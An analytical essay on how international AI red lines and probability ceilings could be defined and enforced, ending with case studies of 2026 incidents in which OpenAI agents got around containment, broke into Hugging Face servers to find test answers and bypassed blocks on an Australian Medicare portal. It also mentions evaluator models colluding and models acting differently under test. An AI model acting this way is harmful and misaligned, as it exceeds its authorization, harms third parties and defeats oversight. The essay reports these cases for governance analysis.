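President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next attempt on 9 November, with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. It produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists as signatories nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on the day the Dutch list came out. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

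The Paris Call does not forbid any kind of AI system or set a threshold. Its closest thing to a yes-or-no commitment is the developers' promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could check whether a company has such a mechanism. It would be harder to show that the mechanism would work against a system that had escaped to someone else's computers, and the words "within their control" seem to exclude that case anyway. The *Global Call* goes further and gives the example of a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately terminate after losing control of it.

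Developers also promise to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent evaluation. A reluctant company could use that wording to avoid doing much. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents. Both measures could make it more likely that someone notices a dangerous event. But the signatories have not agreed to do anything if one of them breaks its promise. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency had announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the two groups behind the *Global Call*, told reporters that the declaration lacked teeth.

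The *Global Call* set a deadline of the end of 2026. Its organizers would have accepted either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching talks on a binding treaty as meeting it, but the Paris Call is neither.

The United States and China came closer to a flat prohibition ten days later. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described their understanding on television the next day. He gave two versions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first was that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked its own target would break the first version. Under the second, a general could order an attack and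 let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

Even the stricter version would be hard to enforce. An observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person approved it, and the records that would show this are military secrets. Bessent mentioned no inspections and no response to a breach. In 2024 the two countries had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, also with no stated penalty. Both agreements may still be useful, because neither government wants a machine to start a war between them, but without a declared consequence they are not red lines as Robinson and colleagues use the term.

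Governments have discussed a ban on autonomous weapons for much longer. Experts began meeting in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and governments have extended the talks several times. In 2023 they asked the negotiating group to draft the elements of a possible agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, but the group was still at work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text, and Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to hold further consultations, and three voted against.

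The drafts would prohibit states from using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. A looser rule would require states to keep a suitable degree of human judgment and control over the rest. The prohibition mostly restates existing law, and the argument over what counts as suitable control has lasted more than a decade. The convention has no inspectors and no sanctions for violations. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, each member state reviews the legality of its own new weapons and does not have to publish the result.

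## When a probability ceiling would count as exceeded

The long argument in Geneva over "suitable control" of autonomous weapons is about how to describe what a treaty forbids. With a probability ceiling, governments would mostly avoid that argument and instead argue about how high to set the ceiling. The ceiling limits the chance of a catastrophe from any kind of system, so it covers dangers the drafters did not foresee.

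The parties would first have to agree on what the number measures. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 could refer to the risk of human extinction or of an accident that kills a few dozen people. Jackson and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The period also matters, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 2.5 percent over 25 years.

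A ceiling can also apply to each developer or to the world as a whole. If ten companies each run a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and the risks are independent, the world's risk is about 1 in 100, although no company has exceeded its own ceiling. A treaty with a ceiling for each company would therefore need some way to limit the total risk.

### The numbers proposed so far

Older industries have used numeric limits for decades, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead,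 which show that a system could do harm but not how likely the harm is.

Few people have proposed a numerical ceiling for AI risk. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reasoned that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He later told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, which would mean several ceilings.

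*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a much higher number, using an economic model that weighs the wealth very powerful AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. If the whole risk comes at the moment AI takes over, developing such AI is worthwhile only when the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the risk continues and grows with consumption, it is never worthwhile. The acceptable probability therefore depends heavily on when the danger comes, which nobody knows.

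The economist Jason Abaluck would use forecasts to trigger regulation but does not set a threshold. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives only an example that would clearly justify immediate action, a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scheme in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the group judged that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent in one scenario. Those figures illustrate what the scheme might achieve and are not proposed ceilings.

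How precisely governments need to estimate the risk depends on where they set the ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. A 20 percent chance spread evenly over 25 years is about 0.9 percent a year, which is nine times a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and nearly a million times the higher of Russell's two limits.

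With a limit as low as Russell's, estimators could disagree by a factor of a thousand and still agree that developers had exceeded it. Such a limit would be almost categorical, in effect banning advanced AI until someone could show that a system was safe. A ceiling nearer to what governments might accept would allow more development, but enforcing it would require roughly accurate estimates.

### How an estimate is made

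The usual method for estimating such a probability comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. For AI, an analyst might write out a scenario in which a criminal group uses a model to attack a power grid. The analyst would estimate how often such groups try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow, then add up the results for many scenarios.

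An engineer can test a reactor valve thousands of times, but most steps in an AI catastrophe have no comparable test data. Laboratory tests show that a model has an ability, but not how often someone will use it successfully. Incident reports are patchy and often leave out what the AI contributed. Analysts therefore rely on experts to fill the gaps, but few experts understand both AI and a field such as power grid defense.

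Small modeling choices can decide whether the estimate is over the ceiling. Suppose an attack needs three steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of the whole attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But an AI that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the three steps always succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. Ten uncertain quantities have 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships would require more guesses.

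The estimates also tend to be too low, because analysts can add up only the scenarios they have thought of. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound. A lower bound can help compare two safeguards, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling needs an upper bound. If the listed scenarios add up to 0.4 in 1,000, the total risk may still be above 1 in 1,000. This weakens the claim that a ceiling covers unforeseen dangers, because the estimate may omit them even though the legal wording includes them.

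The field has no agreed best method for modeling risk in 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Groups that model the same danger in different ways may produce numbers that are hard to compare.

### Who would make it

A developer knows its system best but has the most to lose from a high estimate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single government-backed project, proposes that one team manage the risks and a separate team estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Separating the roles helps against wishful thinking, although both teams would still belong to a project with an interest in succeeding.

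Abaluck would use AI models as evaluators, run by a government agency or its contractor. They would read a company's code, research notes and records of training runs, then forecast specific events. In his example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without certain biological safeguards. The evaluators forecast the chance that, within about a year, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

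Such specific forecasts are harder to dispute afterwards than a general "chance of doom", and the evaluators could update them every day. Abaluck would first test the evaluators on events that happen more often, such as release dates and security incidents. He finds that the best AI models are now about as accurate on public forecasting questions as the median member of the public was in an earlier comparison, but less accurate than forecasters with a proven record.

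The evaluators might also share the flaws of the systems they judge, or even collude with them. Abaluck would use several models from different sources and not tell companies which ones. His proposal is for one country, but under a treaty the United States and China would each have to let a foreign or international evaluator read its companies' most valuable secrets, and neither seems likely to agree.

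An international treaty would more likely use a council of human experts. Finke considers asking the council for one overall probability, such as the chance of extinction over the next 25 years, and using it to decide when governments could relax a limit on AI. He expects governments to object, because one may care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and all of them may be more or less cautious than the council. He also finds that accuracy generally conflicts with verifiability. An overall probability is close to what governments want to know, but they can't check it the way they could check a count of computer chips.

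Someone must also have the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that developers in high-risk industries with mature rules have to show that their risk is acceptably low. If the plausible range for an AI system's risk is 0.1 to 10 in 1,000 and the ceiling is 1 in 1,000, the developer cannot prove that the system is under the ceiling and a regulator cannot prove that it is over, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

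### Three panels and one ceiling

Most proposals would use more than one estimate, so a treaty needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the ceiling is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and three expert panels examine the same evidence. The first estimates the risk at 1 in 20,000, the second at 1 in 2,000 and the third at 1 in 50. These estimates are 0.05, 0.5 and 20 times the ceiling.

The median, or middle estimate, is 0.5, which is under the ceiling. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the three estimates divided by three, is 6.85, which is over it. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.79, which is just under it. A government could therefore use the same three panels' estimates to report truthfully that the risk is half the permitted level or nearly seven times that level.

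The table also shows what happens if the most worried panel raises its estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5.

| Rule | Original result, per 1,000 | Result if the third panel says 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 (under) | 0.5 (under) |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 (under) | 1.71 (over) |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.85 (over) | 66.85 (over) |
| Highest estimate | 20 (over) | 200 (over) |

Each of the first three rules has a good argument in its favor. If each panel is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the actual probability of catastrophe, so it naturally suits someone who wants to be safe. But a single alarmed or dishonest panel can push it over almost any ceiling. The median is less vulnerable because one panel alone cannot push it outside the range of the other two. However, it leaves out the third panel's estimate, even if that panel has noticed something the others missed. The geometric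 mean suits estimates that differ by large factors, but a panel can lower it sharply by reporting a tiny number. If the first panel had said 1 in 2 million, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.17, while the arithmetic mean would barely have changed.

The choice of rule depends on whether governments are more afraid of a catastrophe or of a needless halt, so no calculation can settle which rule is right. But governments can choose one before they see any estimates. Once they have seen the estimates, each would know which rule favors it.

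A similar problem arises when combining different dangers. Abaluck suggests fixing a rule in advance, such as one based on the highest of the separate risks. But suppose five kinds of catastrophe each have a yearly chance of 0.6 in 1,000. The highest risk is under a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is about 3 in 1,000. If the ceiling is meant to limit the total risk, the rule has to add the separate risks and adjust for any overlap.

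### What a quiet decade shows

Experience corrects bad estimates in most fields. An insurer with a wrong flood model will eventually find out from the claims. But a model of AI catastrophe can't be checked against past catastrophes because there haven't been any, and the model is meant to help prevent future ones.

A period without a catastrophe tells us very little. If the yearly risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without catastrophe is

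0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

If the risk is ten times higher, 1 in 100, the chance is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

A quiet decade is therefore likely in both cases. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would end the decade about 52 percent confident that the lower one was correct. It would take about 250 quiet years for the lower risk to become ten times as likely as the higher one. A developer that had been at ten times the ceiling throughout could point to its clean record, and a regulator could not use that record to prove a breach.

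The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year, and a risk that rises as AI improves is worse. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent over 18 months of very fast progress, and three-quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months. The chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe would be about 70 percent. Most people living through those months would have seen nothing to suggest that the last three were much more dangerous.

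Smaller incidents happen more often and can move an estimate up or down. These incidents help only if analysts know how often a small failure leads to a large one, and they would have to estimate that rate too.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Some dangers appear suddenly once people pass a certain point, and fear of that point might persuade governments to cooperate without any penalty. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15 from a separate fund. Players could propose a group target and pledge what they would buy, but neither was binding.

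In some groups, everyone knew they needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, and most of these groups succeeded. In others, the number could be anything from 100 to 200, and the players learned it only afterwards. Cooperation collapsed in these groups, and the typical one bought fewer than 100 chips, the minimum it could have needed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups ranged from €10 to €20, did little harm as long as players knew how many chips they needed.

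This follows from the prices. When a group needs 150 chips and has 149, the next one costs its buyer €1 and saves that player €15. If the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by about one in a hundred, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays the buyer €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy every chip it can, but no selfish player would buy the €1 chips.

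In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg added narrower ranges, including 145 to 155 and 135 to 165. By the same arithmetic, an individual gains by buying an expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Behavior changed sharply around such a dividing line. Groups with little uncertainty often avoided the loss, while those with more almost always suffered it. Reducing the uncertainty is therefore not enough if the range is still wider than that.

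The uncertainty in the experiments was about where the danger began, not about whether someone had broken a rule, so the results do not clearly favor a categorical limit over a ceiling. A breach of a ban on self-replication would be easier to identify than a breach of a probability ceiling, but under either rule governments would not know which copy would cause the disaster. The uncertain groups agreed on targets and still fell short, which suggests that neither kind of limit will hold if those who ignore it face no consequences.

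The ten players were also unlike governments. They were students who played once for a few euros, as equals, and could not punish a cheat. Governments deal with each other for decades, can punish one another, and differ greatly in power. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier, but the money to be made from AI might make it harder. Still, the incentive not to contribute comes from the structure of the game, and AI development seems to have the same structure. A country that gives up a profitable training run bears the whole loss itself and makes only a small, uncertain difference to everyone's safety.

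Climate policy offers a real case. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55 °C, the first calendar year above that level. One hot year does not count as passing the limit, because natural variation can push a single year up or down. Scientists usually judge by an average over about 20 years, so the average alone would confirm a crossing about ten years late.

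Passing 1.5 °C triggers no set response either. The agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone. According to Finke, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the new national climate plans the agreement requires by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The goal has probably influenced many national policies, but it is not a red line in the sense used here.

Governments enforcing an AI ceiling would face the same choice between acting quickly and waiting for steadier estimates. Estimates would fluctuate as new tests came in, so governments might want to average them over a year before acting, but a year could be too long for a fast-moving technology. It would be better to start the response after one estimate above the ceiling and end it only after a run of lower estimates. Abaluck proposes something similar, with development resuming only after the forecast risk has fallen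 for a fixed period.

### Making the estimate itself the trigger

Nobody can observe a probability, but supporters of ceilings have a good solution, which is to make a published estimate the trigger. A treaty can name a body, require it to publish an estimate every three months, and provide that the response begins if the published figure is above 1 in 1,000. Anyone can then check whether and when the body published such a figure.

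The snapback rule for Iran used the same idea, since a notification alone started the 30-day period. In the earlier model, naming an estimator likewise raises e, the chance of establishing a crossing, almost to 1 without requiring agreement on how dangerous AI is. Governments also know exactly when a violator's fear of retaliation begins to fade.

A ceiling designed this way has advantages over a ban. A ban on an act applies only after the act, but an estimate can exceed a ceiling while the system is still a plan. The estimate can also rise because the system combines abilities that are harmless separately, which no list of forbidden abilities would include.

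A developer can also get back under a ceiling by making its system safer. Under a ban, a forbidden system stays forbidden however safe it becomes, so its developer gains nothing by spending more on safeguards. New evidence can change the published estimate without any change to the treaty.

A ceiling on total risk could also catch a gradual rise. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers now judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Small increases can still add up to an intolerable total. If twenty successive models each add 0.1 in 1,000, every one looks acceptable, but the total risk has risen by 2 in 1,000.

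These are serious advantages, and the last section's argument about vague wording does not weaken them. But once the published figure decides whether the ceiling has been exceeded, governments and companies will try to influence whoever publishes it. They could press for friendly experts, withhold data or cut the budget. To avoid the fate of the Syria investigators, an estimator would need a permanent mandate and funding that no single government can cut off.

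The estimating process would also need to withstand pressure from the consequences of its results. If experts know that an estimate of 1.1 will halt a large industry and 0.9 will not, they have a strong reason to settle on 0.9. They could do so without being dishonest, because so many of the inputs are matters of judgment. A treaty could reduce the pressure by having several teams submit sealed estimates, combining them by a fixed formula and publishing them together, so that no team would know its own figure had been decisive.

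Even so, a government that dislikes the result can say that the experts are wrong. It would only have to point to other respectable experts with lower estimates, and there would be some. Disputing a finding that a system had copied itself would be harder, because the government would have to challenge logs and witnesses. France and Germany escaped penalties even though nobody seriously questioned their deficit figures, so a disputed estimate would be even easier to ignore.

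### The asteroid 2024 YR4

An agreed probability has already triggered an international response. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 meters across, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had already agreed to issue a notification for any object larger than about ten meters with more than a 1 percent chance of impact.

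The estimate passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the network issued its notification on 29 January. No government had to show that the asteroid would hit, and it probably would not. Observatories around the world then prioritized observing it. NASA's estimate rose to about 3 percent on 18 February, but further observations reduced it to almost zero within a week.

The asteroid's orbit did not change during those weeks. At first astronomers knew only that it would pass somewhere within a wide zone that included the Earth. As they narrowed the zone, the Earth took up a larger share of it and the probability rose. Then the zone shrank further and no longer included the Earth. An estimate can therefore exceed a ceiling and fall back below it without anyone making a mistake.

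This system worked because astronomers everywhere use the same physics. NASA, the European Space Agency and a group in Italy calculated the risk separately from the same public observations and got similar numbers. There is no accepted theory for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe from observations. Several panels could still work independently, but they might agree only because they had read the same papers or made the same assumptions. Much of their evidence would also be private and come from the companies under examination.

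Nobody had caused the asteroid's approach, either. No company stood to lose money if the estimate rose, and no government had an ally to protect. An AI developer would be the source of the risk and could hire lawyers to dispute the estimate. Some AI models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

The response also cost very little, just a notification and some extra telescope time, so nobody minded that the alarm was probably false. A mission to deflect the asteroid would have cost far more, and the rule did not require one at 1 percent. A halt to AI development would be enormously expensive for the companies and countries involved. Astronomers also needed only a few weeks of observations to settle the matter, but the developer's estimate might stay just above the ceiling for years.

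AI governance cannot rely on the same physics, but it can copy the modest first response. A treaty could set two ceilings, much as the British nuclear regulator uses two numbers. An estimate above the lower ceiling would require a developer to admit inspectors and hand over more evidence. It would also bring governments together, as the 22 leaders proposed in September 2026. Only an estimate above the higher ceiling would require a halt. Governments would be more willing to act on an uncertain estimate if the action were an inspection, and the inspection would give the estimators better evidence before anyone had to decide on a halt.

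## Two AI breaches of 2026 judged under each kind of limit

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that use software to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of an Australian government agency and of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack either organization. No international limit on AI was in force, but the public record is detailed enough to show how a ban on autonomous cyberattack or a probability ceiling would have worked.

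### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they gained internet access anyway. From 11 July, the models broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to their test, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

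On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

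The company had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents but decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

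OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. The nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research separately studied why the models behaved as they did. Both reports came out on 26 August. By then OpenAI had quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach came first, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), but nobody noticed it until August. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI said that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

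After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the rest of the timeline, using government emails published in November. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and did so by writing to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

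Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. His government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited to understand the facts first, and now thought it should have given a warning even with partial information. OpenAI had just reported a newer breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

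| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | From 11 July | 18 June |
| Discovery | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 12 August, by OpenAI |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI informs the victim | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

### What a ban would have settled

Suppose a treaty forbade any AI system to enter someone else's computers without permission unless a person had directed it to. Both breaches would have crossed that line, and the main facts would hardly have been in dispute. OpenAI has admitted that the agents went in on known dates without the owners' permission, and that no person had chosen the targets.

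The wordings that campaigners have published would have given less certain results. The Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on whether a system can do serious damage. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, which is good evidence that they could have done such damage, even if they did not. The Medicare breach is much weaker evidence. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described its impact as "relatively minor". The *Global Call* wording depends on an "uncontrolled release". The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so lawyers could argue for a long time over whether an agent that escapes from a test has been released.

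OpenAI would probably have said that the July breach was a test gone wrong. Governments want companies to test whether their models can hack, and a ban that punished every accident might discourage such tests. But an exemption for cyber tests would not have covered the Medicare breach, because that agent was supposed to look up health spending. An exemption for any kind of evaluation would have covered both breaches but left a large gap in the ban. Drafters could instead excuse a company that had taken reasonable care. Investigators would then have had to decide whether continuing after the alert of 27 June was reasonable, and two honest panels might reach different conclusions.

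If the ban required intent, they would also have had to decide whose intent counted. No one at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning is harder to interpret. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on in order to get the solution. Yet Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A treaty would do better to leave intent out of the definition and consider it only when setting the penalty.

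Intent also affects how much a ban could have prevented. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had obtained them. A threat of sanctions would not have deterred the agents. It could have worked only by making their developer, OpenAI, more careful in May and June, and the first section's example suggests that penalties are a weak incentive to prevent accidents.

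### Whether a state would answer for a company

Treaties bind states, but a company ran these agents. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private company's conduct generally counts as a state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The United States did none of these things here. An AI treaty could address this as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, by requiring each member to prohibit its people and companies from doing what the treaty bans. The United States would then be in breach if it had no such law or did not enforce it. American law already makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, but it is doubtful whether that covers an intrusion no person intended.

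The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to another American company, so the US government could have called the breach a domestic matter. The Medicare breach did far less damage but was plainly international, because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system. A treaty that covered only cross-border harm would therefore have applied more clearly to the less serious breach. A treaty that forbade the act wherever the victim was would avoid this problem, but it would also let other countries judge an incident inside the United States.

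### How long a finding would have taken

OpenAI publicly admitted the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after it began, and the outside researchers reported five weeks later. An international body with the same access could probably have confirmed the crossing in under two months, much faster than any attribution of a chemical attack in Syria. In the Medicare case, Services Australia confirmed the flaw less than a week after opening OpenAI's email, but almost three months after the breach. Establishing fault would have taken longer in both cases. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the country's laws.

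These quick findings depended on the violator's help. Hugging Face detected the attack itself but did not identify the attacker. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon accepted a suggestion at the hearing that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and most of those incidents would presumably have stayed secret otherwise.

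A ban with heavy penalties could discourage this openness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company discovers an old breach, would lose 2 units by reporting it, and has a 5% chance of being found out if it doesn't. The company can expect to lose less by concealing the breach unless the penalty for concealment is above 40, since 5% of 40 is 2. If inspectors or whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure to 25%, a penalty above 8 is enough. A ban on autonomous attacks therefore needs a separate duty to report them, with a much harsher penalty for hiding a breach than for the breach itself. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia was considering.

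### The July attack under a ceiling of 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that a treaty capped the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and that experts had put the risk at 0.5 in 1,000 before July. They learn about Hugging Face and have to revise the estimate. The standard method is Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing such an event in a world heading for catastrophe, divided by the chance of seeing it in a world that is not. Odds and probabilities are almost the same when they are this small, so the experts can multiply 0.5 in 1,000 by the ratio. The estimate passes the ceiling only if the ratio is more than 2. If a panel thinks the attack was 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, its estimate rises to about 0.75 in 1,000, which is still below the ceiling, while a ratio of 5 raises it to about 2.5 in 1,000, which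 is above.

Suppose both panels have read the same logs, accept the same dates, and believe that a world heading for catastrophe would have had a 90 percent chance of such an attack. The first panel thinks a safe world would have had a 60 percent chance of one, because companies everywhere are testing powerful agents behind imperfect barriers, so its ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The second panel puts that chance at 18 percent, because it thinks careful companies would usually have prevented the attack, so its ratio is 0.9 / 0.18 = 5. They disagree about how often this would happen in a world that turns out fine, and no investigator can examine that world. A panel that puts this chance at 50 percent or more cannot get above the ceiling from one such event, whatever else it believes, because no probability is higher than 1 and the ratio is therefore at most 1 / 0.5 = 2.

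Under the ban, by contrast, the dispute was over what the words covered and how careful OpenAI had been. Both questions can be bitterly disputed, but a court can decide them from documents and testimony, and its ruling helps settle the next case. A ruling on the likelihood ratio would favor one group of experts' opinion over another's.

The result also depends on how the experts describe the event. "An agent under test reached an outside system" may be fairly common in safe worlds. "Nearly 700 agents took part in an attack, and their developer did not know for a week" is surely less common, so it may deserve a higher ratio. The experts also have to consider what happened next. If the second panel believes that OpenAI's new safeguards cut the risk by 70 percent, its estimate falls from 2.5 to 0.75, the same as the first panel's. An estimate published in late July might then exceed the ceiling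 when one published in October did not. The starting estimate matters as well. A ratio of 1.25 is enough to reach the ceiling from 0.8 in 1,000, but it takes a ratio of 5 from 0.2 in 1,000.

If the treaty makes a published estimate the trigger and fixes the rule for combining the panels' estimates, it would still be clear on the day whether the ceiling had been crossed, though the losing side would dispute whether the estimate was right. Experts could reduce that problem by publishing their ratios for several kinds of incident in advance. A panel that had committed in June to a ratio of 3 for any break-in by an agent under test could not have chosen a number in July with the consequences in mind. But the ceiling would then work much like a list of forbidden events, each with a weight, and would miss some of the unforeseen dangers it is meant to catch.

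The ceiling would have had two advantages here. Estimators would not have needed to find anyone at fault, or ask whether one American company's attack on another was an international matter. They could also have raised their estimate before 11 July, while agents were already getting around controls inside OpenAI but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. That assumes OpenAI would have passed on the warnings of May and June. Its own security leaders did not grasp their importance at the time, so an outside panel reading a quarterly summary might have missed it too. A panel that met in July would also have known nothing about the Medicare breach.

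### Liu Chong's case for graded levels

Both exercises so far consider only whether each breach crossed the limit. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argues that governments should agree on graded levels of response rather than an abstract red line. His institute is a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Foreign analysts follow its researchers for hints of official thinking, though the researchers' views are not government policy.

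The two breaches give this argument a good deal of support. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents and access to the company's production servers, while the Medicare breach involved a few non-public files on an old statistics portal. Under a single red line, governments would have to treat the two alike or ignore the smaller one. With levels, the Medicare breach might have required only a prompt notice and an explanation, and the Hugging Face breach an outside inspection and a pause in testing. Governments could reserve heavier responses, such as sanctions, for an attack that shut down a hospital. They would also find the mild first step easier to take, as with a treaty that sets two ceilings.

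The best answer is that each level has its own boundary, so governments would have several lines to argue about. A government that did not want to act could accept that something had happened but insist that it belonged at the lowest level. Grading can also slow a response when everyone is acting in good faith. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low", and on 16 September it planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up the next day. A target can also exploit the levels by staying just below the one that carries a serious penalty. Syrian government forces did much the same with chlorine. They began dropping it on towns in Hama province four years before its use first brought missile strikes, in April 2018.

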